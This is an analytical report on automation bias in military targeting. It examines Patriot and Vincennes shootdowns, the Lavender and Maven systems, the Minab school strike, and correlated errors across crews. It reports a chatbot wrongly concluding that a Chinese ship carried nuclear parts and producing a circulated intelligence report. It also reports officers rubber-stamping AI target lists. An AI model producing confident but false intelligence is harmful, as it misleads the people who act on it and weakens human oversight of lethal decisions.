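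The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in harder rounds than in easier ones. But the harder rounds had both shorter time limits and hidden features, so either could have caused the extra switching. The Australian clips allowed more time, but they also differed from Horowitz and Kahn's experiment in almost every other way.

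Whether operators follow a machine's advice also depends on the consequences of refusing it. An officer deciding whether to approve a planned strike can often refuse, ask for more information and return to the target later, so the cautious choice is to reject a recommendation to attack. If an air-defence crew under missile attack refuses, the crew or the people it protects may die. The reluctance that Shereshevsky and colleagues found in strikes with high collateral damage could easily weaken or reverse in air defence.

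### Why distrust does not make errors independent

A soldier who distrusts the machine will catch some of its mistakes just by rejecting more of its recommendations. To be an independent check, the soldier also has to judge each case on evidence that can be right when the machine is wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software recommends 1,000 strikes and 100 of them are wrong. Four crews review the recommendations in different ways.

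| Crew's method | Wrong strikes approved | Right strikes refused | Coincident-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Refuses 30% at random | 70 | 270 | 2.1 |
| Refuses 50% at random | 50 | 450 | 1 |
| Judges each case, with a 10% error rate | 10 | 90 | 1 |

The crew that refuses 30% of recommendations at random distrusts the software, but its errors still depend on the machine's. It decides wrongly on 70% of the wrong recommendations and only 30% of the right ones. It stops 30 wrong strikes, but also 270 right ones.

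A crew that decides by tossing a coin makes errors independently of the machine, because it is wrong half the time whether the machine is right or wrong, but it is a terrible reviewer. A second crew might also err equally often in both cases, yet stop 90 wrong strikes while refusing 90 right ones. The overall rate at which soldiers reject machine advice isn't enough to distinguish either crew from others with the same rate, so experiments have to report refusals separately for right and wrong recommendations.

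In *Black Box Warfare*, soldiers became more reluctant to approve a strike as expected collateral damage rose. That may prevent some of the worst outcomes, but a low estimate of collateral damage doesn't mean the software has identified the target correctly. If the software mistakes a family home for an empty storehouse, the estimate of civilian harm may also be too low. Soldiers would then have little reason to hesitate when hesitating would save lives. If all crews respond to the same estimate, they will tend to make the same decisions, including approving the same mistaken strikes.

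People can also share errors while ignoring the machine, as the Australian cadets did. In one series of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera, which the researchers chose because soldiers and AI systems may both encounter unfamiliar objects in the field.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the cadets' chance of deciding correctly about a stranger in military clothing when the label was wrong. In clear footage, the chance was 94% if the stranger held a rifle but only 32% if the stranger held the camera. In blurred footage, the chance for a stranger with the camera fell to 20%. By these estimates, the cadets shot an unarmed person most of the time, although the researchers describe them as hesitant to shoot.

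The software's labels had little effect on whether cadets spared the person with the camera. By the same model, a correct label would have raised the chance of sparing that person in clear footage only from 32% to about 35%. If a hundred crews had seen the scene as these cadets did, most would have fired on the same unarmed person without deferring to the software. If the software had also mistaken the camera for a rifle, about a third of the crews would have objected.

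## What accident inquiries found about air-defence crews

Accident inquiries cover an important case that the experiments with cadets left out, in which a trained crew is in combat and its usually reliable weapon makes a mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner, although the ship's sensors had tracked the plane accurately.

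### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF board of inquiry. The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew queried the object by IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a system in which friendly aircraft automatically answer a radio signal, and got no reply. It had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

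The crew had obeyed its rules of engagement. A descending Tornado met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because the designers had based them on the many types available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been narrower and based on the threat known to exist in Iraq.

The IFF query was a weaker check than it looked because the software had already counted the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its own crew didn't know about. Even a sceptical air-defence crew relying on that query would have made the same error as the software, because both depended on the missing reply and not because the crew deferred to the machine.

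The crew had few other ways to check. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a second form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board thought that a crew with a view of the wider airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

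The crew could also have waited, and the board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been risky, though, because a real missile could have destroyed the radar. The Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The board listed this training among the contributory factors, which is the best evidence that deference to the system played a part.

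According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed IFF and found that the air-defence crew had followed existing procedures.

### The F/A-18

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that after the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a "second look" before a battery fired. Batteries kept the software in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it, but put their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

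On 2 April, the system reported a nonexistent ballistic missile, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a missile, but found an F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

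The director could have checked which mode the batteries were in, and either did not know or forgot what the order would do. Hawley does not say how much time was available, but he notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for a higher headquarters to authorise each shot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight when there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command eventually decided against any disciplinary action.

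Other accounts put more blame on the soldiers. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary gave no details. Hawley maintains that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that it had hit an aircraft. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes that Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could generate "ghost tracks" resembling ballistic missiles, which might explain why two batteries misidentified the jet at once.

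The crew that shot down the Tornado made a commission error, deciding to fire on the basis of a wrong label. In Hawley's account of the second shootdown, the director took the false track seriously but had not decided to fire. People had tried to keep that decision for themselves but had misunderstood how the machine would respond. A more sceptical crew might have prevented either accident, but a sceptical director could still have misunderstood what "ready" meant in automatic mode.

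Scharre argues that crews can act as circuit breakers once a weapon has visibly failed. The Patriot units did react to the first failure, but their safeguard lasted only ten days. After the second failure, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot didn't fire again in that campaign, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft. Hawley considers it lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

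### Trust in the software

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and that operators had been trained to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in thirty days of war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The some 60 batteries in the field could have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could lead to a shootdown.

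Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But *Not by widgets alone*, Hawley's 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal, reports that two of the eleven engagements by American batteries destroyed friendly aircraft. A system can be right about nearly every object it tracks and still be wrong almost a fifth of the times it fires. A crew that judged the software by its record on all tracks would have trusted it too much at launch.

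The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had performed very poorly. Exercises had already exposed this weakness, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

Hawley's team began its own investigation in 2004 at the request of Major General Michael Vane, then in charge of the Army's air-defence centre. Vane was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation", as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) report in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. The team studied documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train. The two main causes it identified were that designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the result, and that crews had then relied on the automation uncritically.

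Hawley traces this reliance to the history of the automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told him the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft and missiles are much easier to confuse, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army considered Patriot a great success against Iraqi missiles. The Army then cut operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. An Army board of inquiry later criticised "rote" drills and a "blind faith in technology".

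Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode. This fits the evidence on the Tornado well, but his team did not measure how often crews accepted wrong labels or compare poorly trained crews with better-trained ones.

Hawley also says that he warned of the danger in a 1992 working paper, which an Army investigator told him had "predicted everything that happened". If so, his warning was not hindsight, but outsiders can't easily check this because the published version, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), already discusses the shootdowns. Operational tests offer better support. According to Hawley, similar incidents continued when tests of later software departed from the script, even though the Army had added such cases to its training.

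### Software that users could not correct

Ding places the main cause earlier, in how the military buys software. Contractors usually follow the waterfall model, a fixed sequence from requirements through design to testing. Operators can comment only near the end, when changes are expensive. As a result, he argues, crews receive confusing displays, developers miss problems that users would have noticed, and known faults go uncorrected.

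Ding also considers "normal accidents" theory, which holds that complex, tightly linked systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody could have foreseen. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Unwarranted trust and poor training (Hawley) | With the same software, crews taught to question it fire on fewer friendly aircraft |
| Poor feedback from users to developers (Ding) | Users know the fault, or would have found it early; good crews still struggle until developers fix it |
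| Normal accidents | The parts interact in a way that neither users nor designers could reasonably have expected |

The Tornado case fits both Ding's account and Hawley's. According to Scharre, whom Ding cites, operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault, as Ding would predict, and nobody taught crews about it, which supports Hawley.

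Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they would have had so little time and information to overrule the software. The RAF board's findings count against this, at least for the Tornado. If waiting slightly longer to decide would probably have saved the aircraft, the Army could have made crews more likely to wait by changing its training and firing doctrine, even with the same software.

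The F/A-18 case gives Ding stronger support. Ghost tracks are the kind of surprise that normal accidents theory predicts, as he acknowledges. But the fatal order resulted from a makeshift arrangement that crews had adopted because they wanted a second look. After the war, the Army added a control that users had needed during it, called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system fires. Even so, Hawley's team found that design changes like this one made more training necessary.

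The two accounts are more alike than they appear in the table. Hawley's team also blamed decisions made years earlier by developers, testers, trainers and commanders, and Ding interviewed Hawley for his study. The accounts differ mainly on how to make crews a better check on machine errors. Training can help a crew use the evidence it has, but the crew will still lack any evidence that the display leaves out.

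Ding's example of a better process is the software that scheduled flights for the 2021 Kabul evacuation. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed a serious problem within twelve hours. This supports seeking user feedback, but scheduling aircraft is very different from deciding in a minute whether to fire on one.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. The ship's Aegis combat system linked its radar, displays and weapons control. The crew misidentified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. Captain Will Rogers, who had less than five minutes to decide, fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board the airliner.

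The airliner was in fact climbing. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that Aegis had worked as designed and had collected accurate data (Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988). The Vincennes case therefore seems to be the opposite of the Patriot cases, since the machine was correct and the crew was mistaken.

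The Aegis crew had correct data on the airliner's altitude, but no correct identification to overrule. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, a judgement it left to people, and that the sensors gave no clear sign that the contact was not an F-14. Some later summaries overstate the contrast. For example, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) states that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian aircraft.

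An operator labelled the airliner an F-14 after picking up an IFF code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had aimed the IFF equipment at the airfield, and the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so the code may have come from another aircraft.

Something similar may explain the reported descent. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about the contact by its original track number, 4474. The computer had by then given Flight 655 a different number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending, so the answer Rogers received described the jet. Ding, drawing on a 1992 thesis by Kristen Ann Dotterway, adds that the crew should have had an alert when the number changed. Alternatively, someone may have misread the decreasing distance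 to the aircraft as its altitude.

If the track-number account is right, the crew queried the computer and believed the data it returned, rather than overriding good data, so the Vincennes contrasts less clearly with Patriot than it first appears. The display also lacked an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitudes during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s, but his managers had some reasonable objections, including limited screen space. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended looking into adding one.

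Crowe doubted that the altitude error changed the outcome, because the contact was still approaching, had not answered warnings and was already "assumed hostile". But he was not a neutral judge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had released the claim that the plane was diving. He also noted that three other crew members had supported the report of a descent, but that it was unclear whether they had reached that belief independently, so the four people in the room may have provided only one independent check.

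The captain of a nearby ship, the USS Sides, could have provided a better check. He saw the contact climbing on his own radar, detected none of an F-14's electronic emissions, and concluded that it was an airliner. His judgement was independent and correct, but he didn't pass it on because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture. Of everything that happened that day, his trust in the more advanced system comes closest to automation bias.

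### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare Patriot and Aegis to argue that organisations shape automation bias. The two systems have similar modes, from manual identification to automatic firing. The Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default in its 2002 guidance and emphasised drills in training. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. The Navy warned them in a training manual that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may malfunction.

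The comparison makes it plausible that deference depends on what an organisation teaches and rewards, as well as on individual psychology. It can't show how large the effect is. Patriot had been defending against ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion, and the accidents happened fifteen years apart. The Navy manual dates from 1991, so it doesn't show what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988. It also told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get a correct IFF reply, a rule that would not have saved the Tornado.

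The Army's history is stronger evidence because it involves one weapon and one service. The Army first told crews to avoid the automatic mode, then made it the default, then required extra consent after the shootdowns. The software also changed over those years, but these policy changes were decisions about how far to trust the software, and they applied to every crew under the same doctrine.

The Navy's emphasis on human judgement has not prevented further accidents. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a crew under stress after an attack from Yemen that came earlier than expected, and many contributing problems, some of them systemic.

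### Errors that crews caught

Inquiries start from accidents, so they can't show how often crews prevent them. Suppose Patriot crews had shot down two friendly aircraft during the war because the software had labelled them as missiles. Investigators would have had the same two wrecks to examine whether the software had mislabelled two aircraft or 200. In the first case the crews would have caught none of its errors, and in the second they would have caught 99%.

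The true number may have been higher than two. One American pilot, whom Ding quotes, complained that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft "on a regular basis". One such incident led an F-16 pilot to destroy a Patriot radar. Hawley also heard anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 war. But a radar lock is not a decision to fire, and nobody has published a count of how often crews held fire because they doubted a label.

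Knowing the outcome also makes the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time. Investigators also have their own interests. Ding argues that military boards, usually staffed by operators, tend to avoid examining the senior officials who bought the system. His own interviews with engineers, held decades later, have the opposite bias, because people who lost an argument about a design may remember it as more decisive than it was.

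The judgement of the Sides's captain is on record only because the Vincennes fired. If he had radioed it to the Vincennes and persuaded Rogers to wait, Flight 655 would probably have landed in Dubai, and no inquiry would have recorded the error he had caught.

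## What is reported about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Public information about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran comes mostly from journalism based on anonymous sources, plus some short official statements. The boards that investigated the Patriot shootdowns and the Vincennes, by contrast, could question crews and examine equipment. In Gaza and Iran, software recommended targets and people approved them. When a reviewer approved a wrong target, they may have deferred to the software or checked its recommendation against the same faulty data it had used. Commanders may also have asked for no real check, or left no time for one.

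### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, described a program that had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants to be killed. The investigation's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets, according to the reprint by Progressive Hub.

According to the summary in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target to make sure it was male. The investigation put Lavender's error rate at 10%, according to a commentary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

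The Israeli military disputes this account of the human role. According to the Inquirer, it confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said that the output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a reply quoted by The Conversation, it said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) calls the two accounts partly consistent and locates the legal problem in what happens after the machine's initial analysis. The military's reply describes what analysts have to do, while Abraham's sources describe what they did, so both could be accurate if officers broke the rule or if 20 seconds counted as an examination.

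The 10% is the software's own error rate and the 20 seconds is one officer's estimate, so neither figure shows how often officers caught Lavender's mistakes. Confirming that a target is male would catch the error if the software had marked a woman, but not if it had wrongly marked a man as a militant. If officers checked nothing else and the 10% held for men, they would have approved about 100 wrong targets in every 1,000.

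If Abraham's sources are right, army policy was the main reason officers in Gaza approved the software's lists wholesale. Officers who skip the raw intelligence because the army lets them may not be showing automation bias, since nobody knows what they would have done if told to check. The policy may also explain why these officers approved the lists while Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments could be wary of software.

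Some in the military appear to have wanted less human review before the war. Abraham cites a 2021 book by "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom +972 identified as the commander of intelligence unit 8200. The general complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Haste also limited human review. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence source who told Middle East Eye in 2023 that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". But the lack of time was partly the commanders' choice, because they decided how many targets they wanted and how many people would review them.

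Abraham also reported a permissive policy on civilian casualties. The New York Times supported this in December 2024, reporting that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had kept to the law. Under such an order, an officer could correctly identify a militant and still approve a strike that killed the militant's neighbours, so the civilian death toll is a poor measure of how well people checked the software.

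### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing mostly children. Keating reports more than 150 deaths, and Klare (2026) reports over 170 in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike and later said he would accept the results of the Pentagon's investigation. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. An American official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial findings indicated US responsibility. The Post attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target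 list.

WRTV reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Reuters found that the school had its own website. According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images showed that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. An entry that still treated the building as part of the base was therefore about a decade out of date.

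The role of the Maven Smart System is less clear. Maven, a command and targeting platform built by Palantir, draws on language models such as Anthropic's Claude. According to Klare, senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven in the campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. This doesn't establish that Maven selected the school. The Decoder reports that Claude, within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reports that Claude helps identify points of interest and does not directly create targets.

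On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified a school struck in Iran as a target. The New York Times reports that investigators examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame people. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the military had interviewed service members involved in the strike but had not released its results.

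Two later reports suggest that the military already had the information needed to prevent the strike. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's databases did not exchange information. In July three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform contained such warnings.

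If CNN's sources are right, people disregarded a machine's warning, which is almost the reverse of automation bias. "Expediency" could mean that officers were rushed, or that someone senior had decided to accept the risk of old data. Several outlets reported from their own sources that the data was outdated, so the evidence for that is good. The evidence for haste or policy comes from three anonymous people. No published evidence shows that a reviewer approved the school as a target because Maven had recommended it.

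In September 2026, according to Keating, Bloomberg reported that Palantir had upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This could help if the review looks for newer images or compares separate databases, but rereading the same entry will only lead to the same conclusion. More alerts will also do little if officers are free to ignore them, as CNN's sources say they did before Minab.

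### How outdated data misleads careful reviewers

Semafor notes that the site would still have looked like part of the base to anyone working from old files, unless they compared recent satellite photographs with earlier ones. Reviewers relying on those files could distrust the software, examine every file and still approve the strike. Their mistake would come from the data that they and the software both use, not from deference to the software.

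Suppose, with invented numbers, that software recommends 1,000 targets and 30 of them are wrong. In 10 cases, the software has misread good evidence. In the other 20, the database lists a barracks that has since become a school or clinic. Three groups review the whole list. The second and third groups decide independently and misjudge the evidence in front of them one time in ten.

| Reviewers | Software misreadings approved (of 10) | Outdated entries approved (of 20) | Total wrong strikes |
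|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Judge each case from the same database | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| Judge each case from new images | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The second group doesn't defer at all and catches nine of the ten misreadings. It also rejects two of the outdated entries, but only because it mistakenly rejects a tenth of everything that looks sound. Removing deference prevents 11 of the 30 wrong strikes in this example, and new images prevent another 16.

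Hiding the software's recommendation until reviewers had decided would not help with the outdated entries. A test comparing reviewers with and without the recommendation would also miss the problem, or lead researchers to blame the difficulty of the cases, because both groups would use the same database. Anyone with a recent photograph could judge most of these cases correctly, so the test needs a third group with fresh data. The Tornado's broken IFF had a similar effect, because the missing reply misled both the software and the crew that queried the aircraft.

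Outdated data does not excuse everyone who relied on it. A reviewer who can see that nobody has checked a site for ten years may have reason to doubt the entry, even if its content looks convincing, and can ask for a new image. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using old intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions. Semafor's account and CNN's can both be true if the warnings reached senior officials but not the people reviewing the target. If the reviewers also saw the warnings, they had less excuse for relying on the data.

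In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that corrupt or outdated data can pass directly into decisions to use force "even where a human remains formally in control". They treat automation bias as a separate problem, which seems right. They also remark that such software shapes the choice before a person is involved, which applies to both problems. A commander who sees one ranked list may not know which entries come from last week's images and which from a 2013 file.

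### The report on the Chinese ship

In the Chinese ship case, people caught the error before anyone took irreversible action based on it. The original CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), dates the incident to spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It cites four anonymous sources, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false".

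Schuler (2026) recounts CNN's report of the incident in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

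Keating wrote that nobody knew how the error came to light, but according to Schuler's summary, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. It is still unclear who asked for that closer look, or why. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

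Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That is the most likely explanation for what the analyst did, although CNN's account doesn't show what checks the analyst made. It explains the recipients' trust in the report less well. The report was in the usual format, which would normally mean that an analyst had weighed the evidence, and the recipients may not have known that a chatbot had done much of the work, so their trust was closer to trust in a colleague than in a machine.

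Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on.

Checking the underlying intelligence caught the error here because the chatbot had misread it. At Minab the underlying data was wrong, so the same check would probably have confirmed the target. The ship was also a single, unusual case that could have led to a confrontation with China, so it may have received more attention than one entry among a thousand.

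### Records that could separate the explanations

An overall approval rate proves little by itself, as in the experiments with soldiers. Investigators would need to know each decision, how long it took, what evidence was on file and what the target later turned out to be.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Deference | Reviewers approve wrong targets despite contrary evidence on file, and reject more of them when they judge the same files without the recommendation |
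| Shared data | Reviewers catch the software's misreadings but approve targets with outdated entries, even after long reviews |
| Deliberate policy | Approval rates and review times change across all reviewers when commanders issue a new order |
| Haste | The same reviewers catch fewer errors when they have more targets to review |

In Gaza, logs of how long each file stayed open would directly test the 20-second claim. Rejection rates from before and after the army approved wholesale use of Lavender's lists would help show how much difference that approval made. For the Chinese ship, the chatbot's log and a record of the documents the analyst opened might settle whether the analyst checked anything.

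The Iran campaign could be used to test whether haste causes targeting errors. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. That is about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and roughly 400 a day afterwards. Many people can review targets at once, and planners may have prepared the first day's list long before, so these rates don't show how long anyone had to decide on each target. But if haste caused many errors, targets that officers approved in the busiest hours should have turned out wrong more often than other targets of the same type with equally recent data.

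Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked as programmed and that people may have been unable to keep up. This is plausible, but working as programmed is a low standard for a system that processes old data faster. One of those officials, Steven Feldstein, now at the Carnegie Endowment, said that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If so, commanders had asked for the pace that may have overwhelmed reviewers.

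Of these records, later accuracy is the hardest for outsiders to obtain. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of AI in Somalia had reduced civilian harm, which rose after the AI was introduced. This counts against assuming that such software makes strikes more careful. But the rise could also have come from looser rules or more strikes, and only the military's own logs, not casualty counts, could show which recommendations a reviewer had rejected.

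## From one deferring operator to a whole fleet

A software fault can affect every battery in a fleet at once. The damage then depends on how many crews approve the wrong target. One crew's error rate is enough to predict the average number of wrongful shots, but not how often nearly the whole fleet will fire.

### One fault and a hundred crews

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software update makes 100 batteries misclassify friendly transport planes as enemy bombers. Each battery has one such plane in its sector and nominates it as a target. Crews judging for themselves approve 25% of these nominations and deferring crews approve 60%, the same rates as in the earlier example of a single crew. Deference therefore raises the expected number of wrongful shots from 25 to 60.

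If the deferring crews decide independently of one another, the total stays close to 60. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 5. In roughly 19 incidents out of 20, the fleet would fire on between 50 and 70 planes.

But the crews' readiness to approve may depend on something they share, such as the alert level. Suppose every crew approves 90% of wrong nominations on high alert and 30% at other times, and the fleet is on high alert half the time. The average is still 60, but each incident now produces either about 90 wrongful shots or about 30. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is the sum of the chance variation at a given alert level (15 on average) and the variation between levels (30², or 900). The standard deviation is therefore √915, or about 30.

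| Fleet of 100 crews | Average wrongful shots | Standard deviation | Chance that none of ten crews objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judge for themselves (25%) | 25 | 4 | About 1 in a million |
| All defer at the same rate (60%) | 60 | 5 | 0.6% |
| All at 90% on some days and 30% on others | 60 | 30 | 17% |
| Half always at 90%, half always at 30% | 60 | 4 | 0.1%, with five crews of each kind |

Lasting differences between crews protect against mass failure, while changes that affect all crews on the same day make it more likely. Skitka's first experiment provides some evidence of lasting differences. If every aided student had had the same 65% chance of following each wrong directive, only about 8% would have followed all six, but nearly a quarter did. Crews may differ less in a military that selects and drills them to a common standard.

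Looking at crews two at a time can understate the effect of dependence between them. When all crews share an alert level, two crews both approve a wrong nomination in 45% of incidents, 1.25 times the 36% expected if they were independent. The ratio rises to 1.75 for three crews all approving and about 29 for ten. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a similar result for simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. Independent advisers would all be wrong about once in 20 million questions. This happened about once in 2,000 questions with a moderate correlation between advisers, and about once in 66 with a stronger one.

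A shared alert level also makes exercises misleading. If a military tested all 100 crews on a quiet day, it would find that they approved about 30% of wrong nominations, and the large number of crews would make the figure look precise. Testing more crews on the same day wouldn't show how many they would approve at other alert levels.

Whether the wider spread is worse depends on what counts as a disaster. Suppose 80 wrongful shots would start a war. Deferring crews who decide independently would reach 80 in fewer than one incident in 10,000, but crews who share an alert level would reach it about half the time. If 50 shots were enough, the independent crews would reach it almost every time, and the crews who share an alert level still only about half the time. When crews defer this much, making them independent of one another can't prevent a disaster if the average number of wrongful shots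 is already enough to cause it.

### How one objection can help other crews

A crew's objection protects the plane in its own sector, but it protects planes elsewhere only if other crews hear it before firing and act on it. The captain of the USS Sides was right about Flight 655, but he never told the Vincennes.

Timing can matter more than the rate of deference. Suppose the 100 crews decide one after another, and the first objection stops all the rest. Crews judging for themselves would fire on an average of 0.3 planes before somebody objected, and crews deferring independently would fire on 1.5. Crews who share an alert level would fire on an average of 4.7, with about nine on high alert and fewer than one at other times. If all the crews decide in the same minute, the averages go back to 25, 60 and 60.

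Letting any objection stop the fleet would be dangerous in a real attack. If ten crews assess each incoming missile and each independently doubts one real missile in ten, about 65% of real missiles will draw an objection from at least one crew. An objection could instead prompt the other crews to look again, but that would also take time.
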